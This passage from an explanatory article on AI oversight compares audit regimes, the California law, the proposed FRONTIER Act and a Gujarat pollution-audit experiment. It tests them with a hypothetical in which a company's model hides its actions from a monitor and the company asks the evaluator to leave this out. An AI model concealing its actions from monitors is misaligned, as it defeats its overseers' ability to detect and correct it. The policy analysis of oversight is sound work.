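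Unlike the accord, financial audits are also backed by shareholders who can sue over false accounts, an SEC that can investigate, and a separate regulator that inspects the auditors' work. An AI company that chooses and pays its auditor and receives the report privately copies the form of a financial audit without these safeguards. It is much like a Gujarat factory before the experiment, except that the factory's auditor had to send the report to the regulator.

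### Audit laws

NPR reported in autumn 2026 that no law yet required companies to submit to outside evaluations. The EU only recommends that large developers use outside evaluators. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required annual independent audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The state's current law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, so a company that hardly used any can comply by saying so.

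Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal mandate could change this. A mandate would also have to cover the terms of an evaluation, because a law that left the length to the company would allow one as short as SecureBio's test of OpenAI's Astra model. SecureBio agreed to five days and got four working days, less than a quarter of the time AEF-1 treats as often necessary.

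The California law also protects employees who work on serious risks if they report them to the state's attorney general, who can seek penalties when a developer makes materially false statements about those risks. When staff are lent between organizations, this protection covers an OpenAI engineer but probably not an Apollo evaluator working alongside, because the evaluator works for Apollo.

The proposed FRONTIER Act would license independent organisations to verify AI companies' safety. It would also provide supervision of the inspectors, which is the part of the Gujarat design that the accord leaves out. A licensing authority could revoke the licence of an organisation that hid findings, so an evaluator would face a risk in withholding findings as well as in reporting them.

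Licensing wouldn't be enough if each company could still choose and pay its own verifier. If ten organisations hold licences and one is noticeably more lenient than the rest, it will attract customers without breaking any rules, and the other nine will have a reason to become more lenient too. Assigning verifiers at random would prevent this, but so few organisations are qualified, and so many have conflicts of interest, that a given company might have only two or three eligible verifiers.

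### When a lender suppresses a finding

The designs are easiest to compare in a single case. An outside evaluator finds signs that Larch's model has been hiding its actions from a monitor. Larch refuses to hand over the logs that would prove it, and asks the evaluator to leave the matter out of the report.

| Design | Who learns of it | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's experimental system | The second team, if it checks that plant | The state regulator |
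| Hassabis's body, voluntary phase | Its testers, and its government supervisor on inspection | The body can publish, but Larch can withdraw its model |
| Hassabis's body, compulsory phase | The same people | The body can block the release in the United States |
| The companies' standards authority | The auditor, and the authority if the auditor complains | Unclear, since nobody has set out its powers |
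| The White House accord | The auditor and Larch's board | Larch's board |
| California's present law | The attorney general, if an employee comes forward | The attorney general |
| The proposed FRONTIER Act | The licensed verifier, and the licensing authority if it inspects | The authority, at least against the verifier |

Under the accord, the news stays inside Larch unless somebody leaks it. It might also come out through the Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the task force. The commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might have a case if Larch publicly claimed that an auditor had found no problems, but probably not if Larch said nothing.

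The standards authority would do somewhat better, because an auditor could complain to someone outside Larch. But Larch and its rivals would have set up the authority, and it might decide whether the auditor kept its certificate. The rivals might welcome a complaint that embarrassed Larch, but they might also be wary of it because the next one could be about them.

Hassabis's body passes the test best once its powers are compulsory, because Larch then can't sell the model in the United States until the body is satisfied. But threatening to block a release doesn't work if Larch uses the model only internally, and the hidden actions in this case might well have happened inside the company.

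Almost all the designs also rely on the first evaluator to report what they find. Gujarat's didn't, because a second team measured the chimney without asking the auditor's opinion. An AI oversight body could do something similar by having a small team of its own, with no secondees from the company concerned, repeat a randomly chosen tenth of evaluations. Larch would have to agree beforehand to reopen access for this team. If an evaluator dropped a finding, a colleague might then discover it six weeks later.

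A simpler step would be to change who receives the auditor's report. The companies could agree that the auditor sends the full text on the same day to Larch's board and to someone outside Larch who is cleared to read it. The government's testing centre is the natural outside recipient, but it has stopped publishing its own reports and may be answering informally to the White House. A second copy should therefore go to someone neither Larch nor the administration controls, such as a court-appointed monitor or the independent members of a future authority's board.
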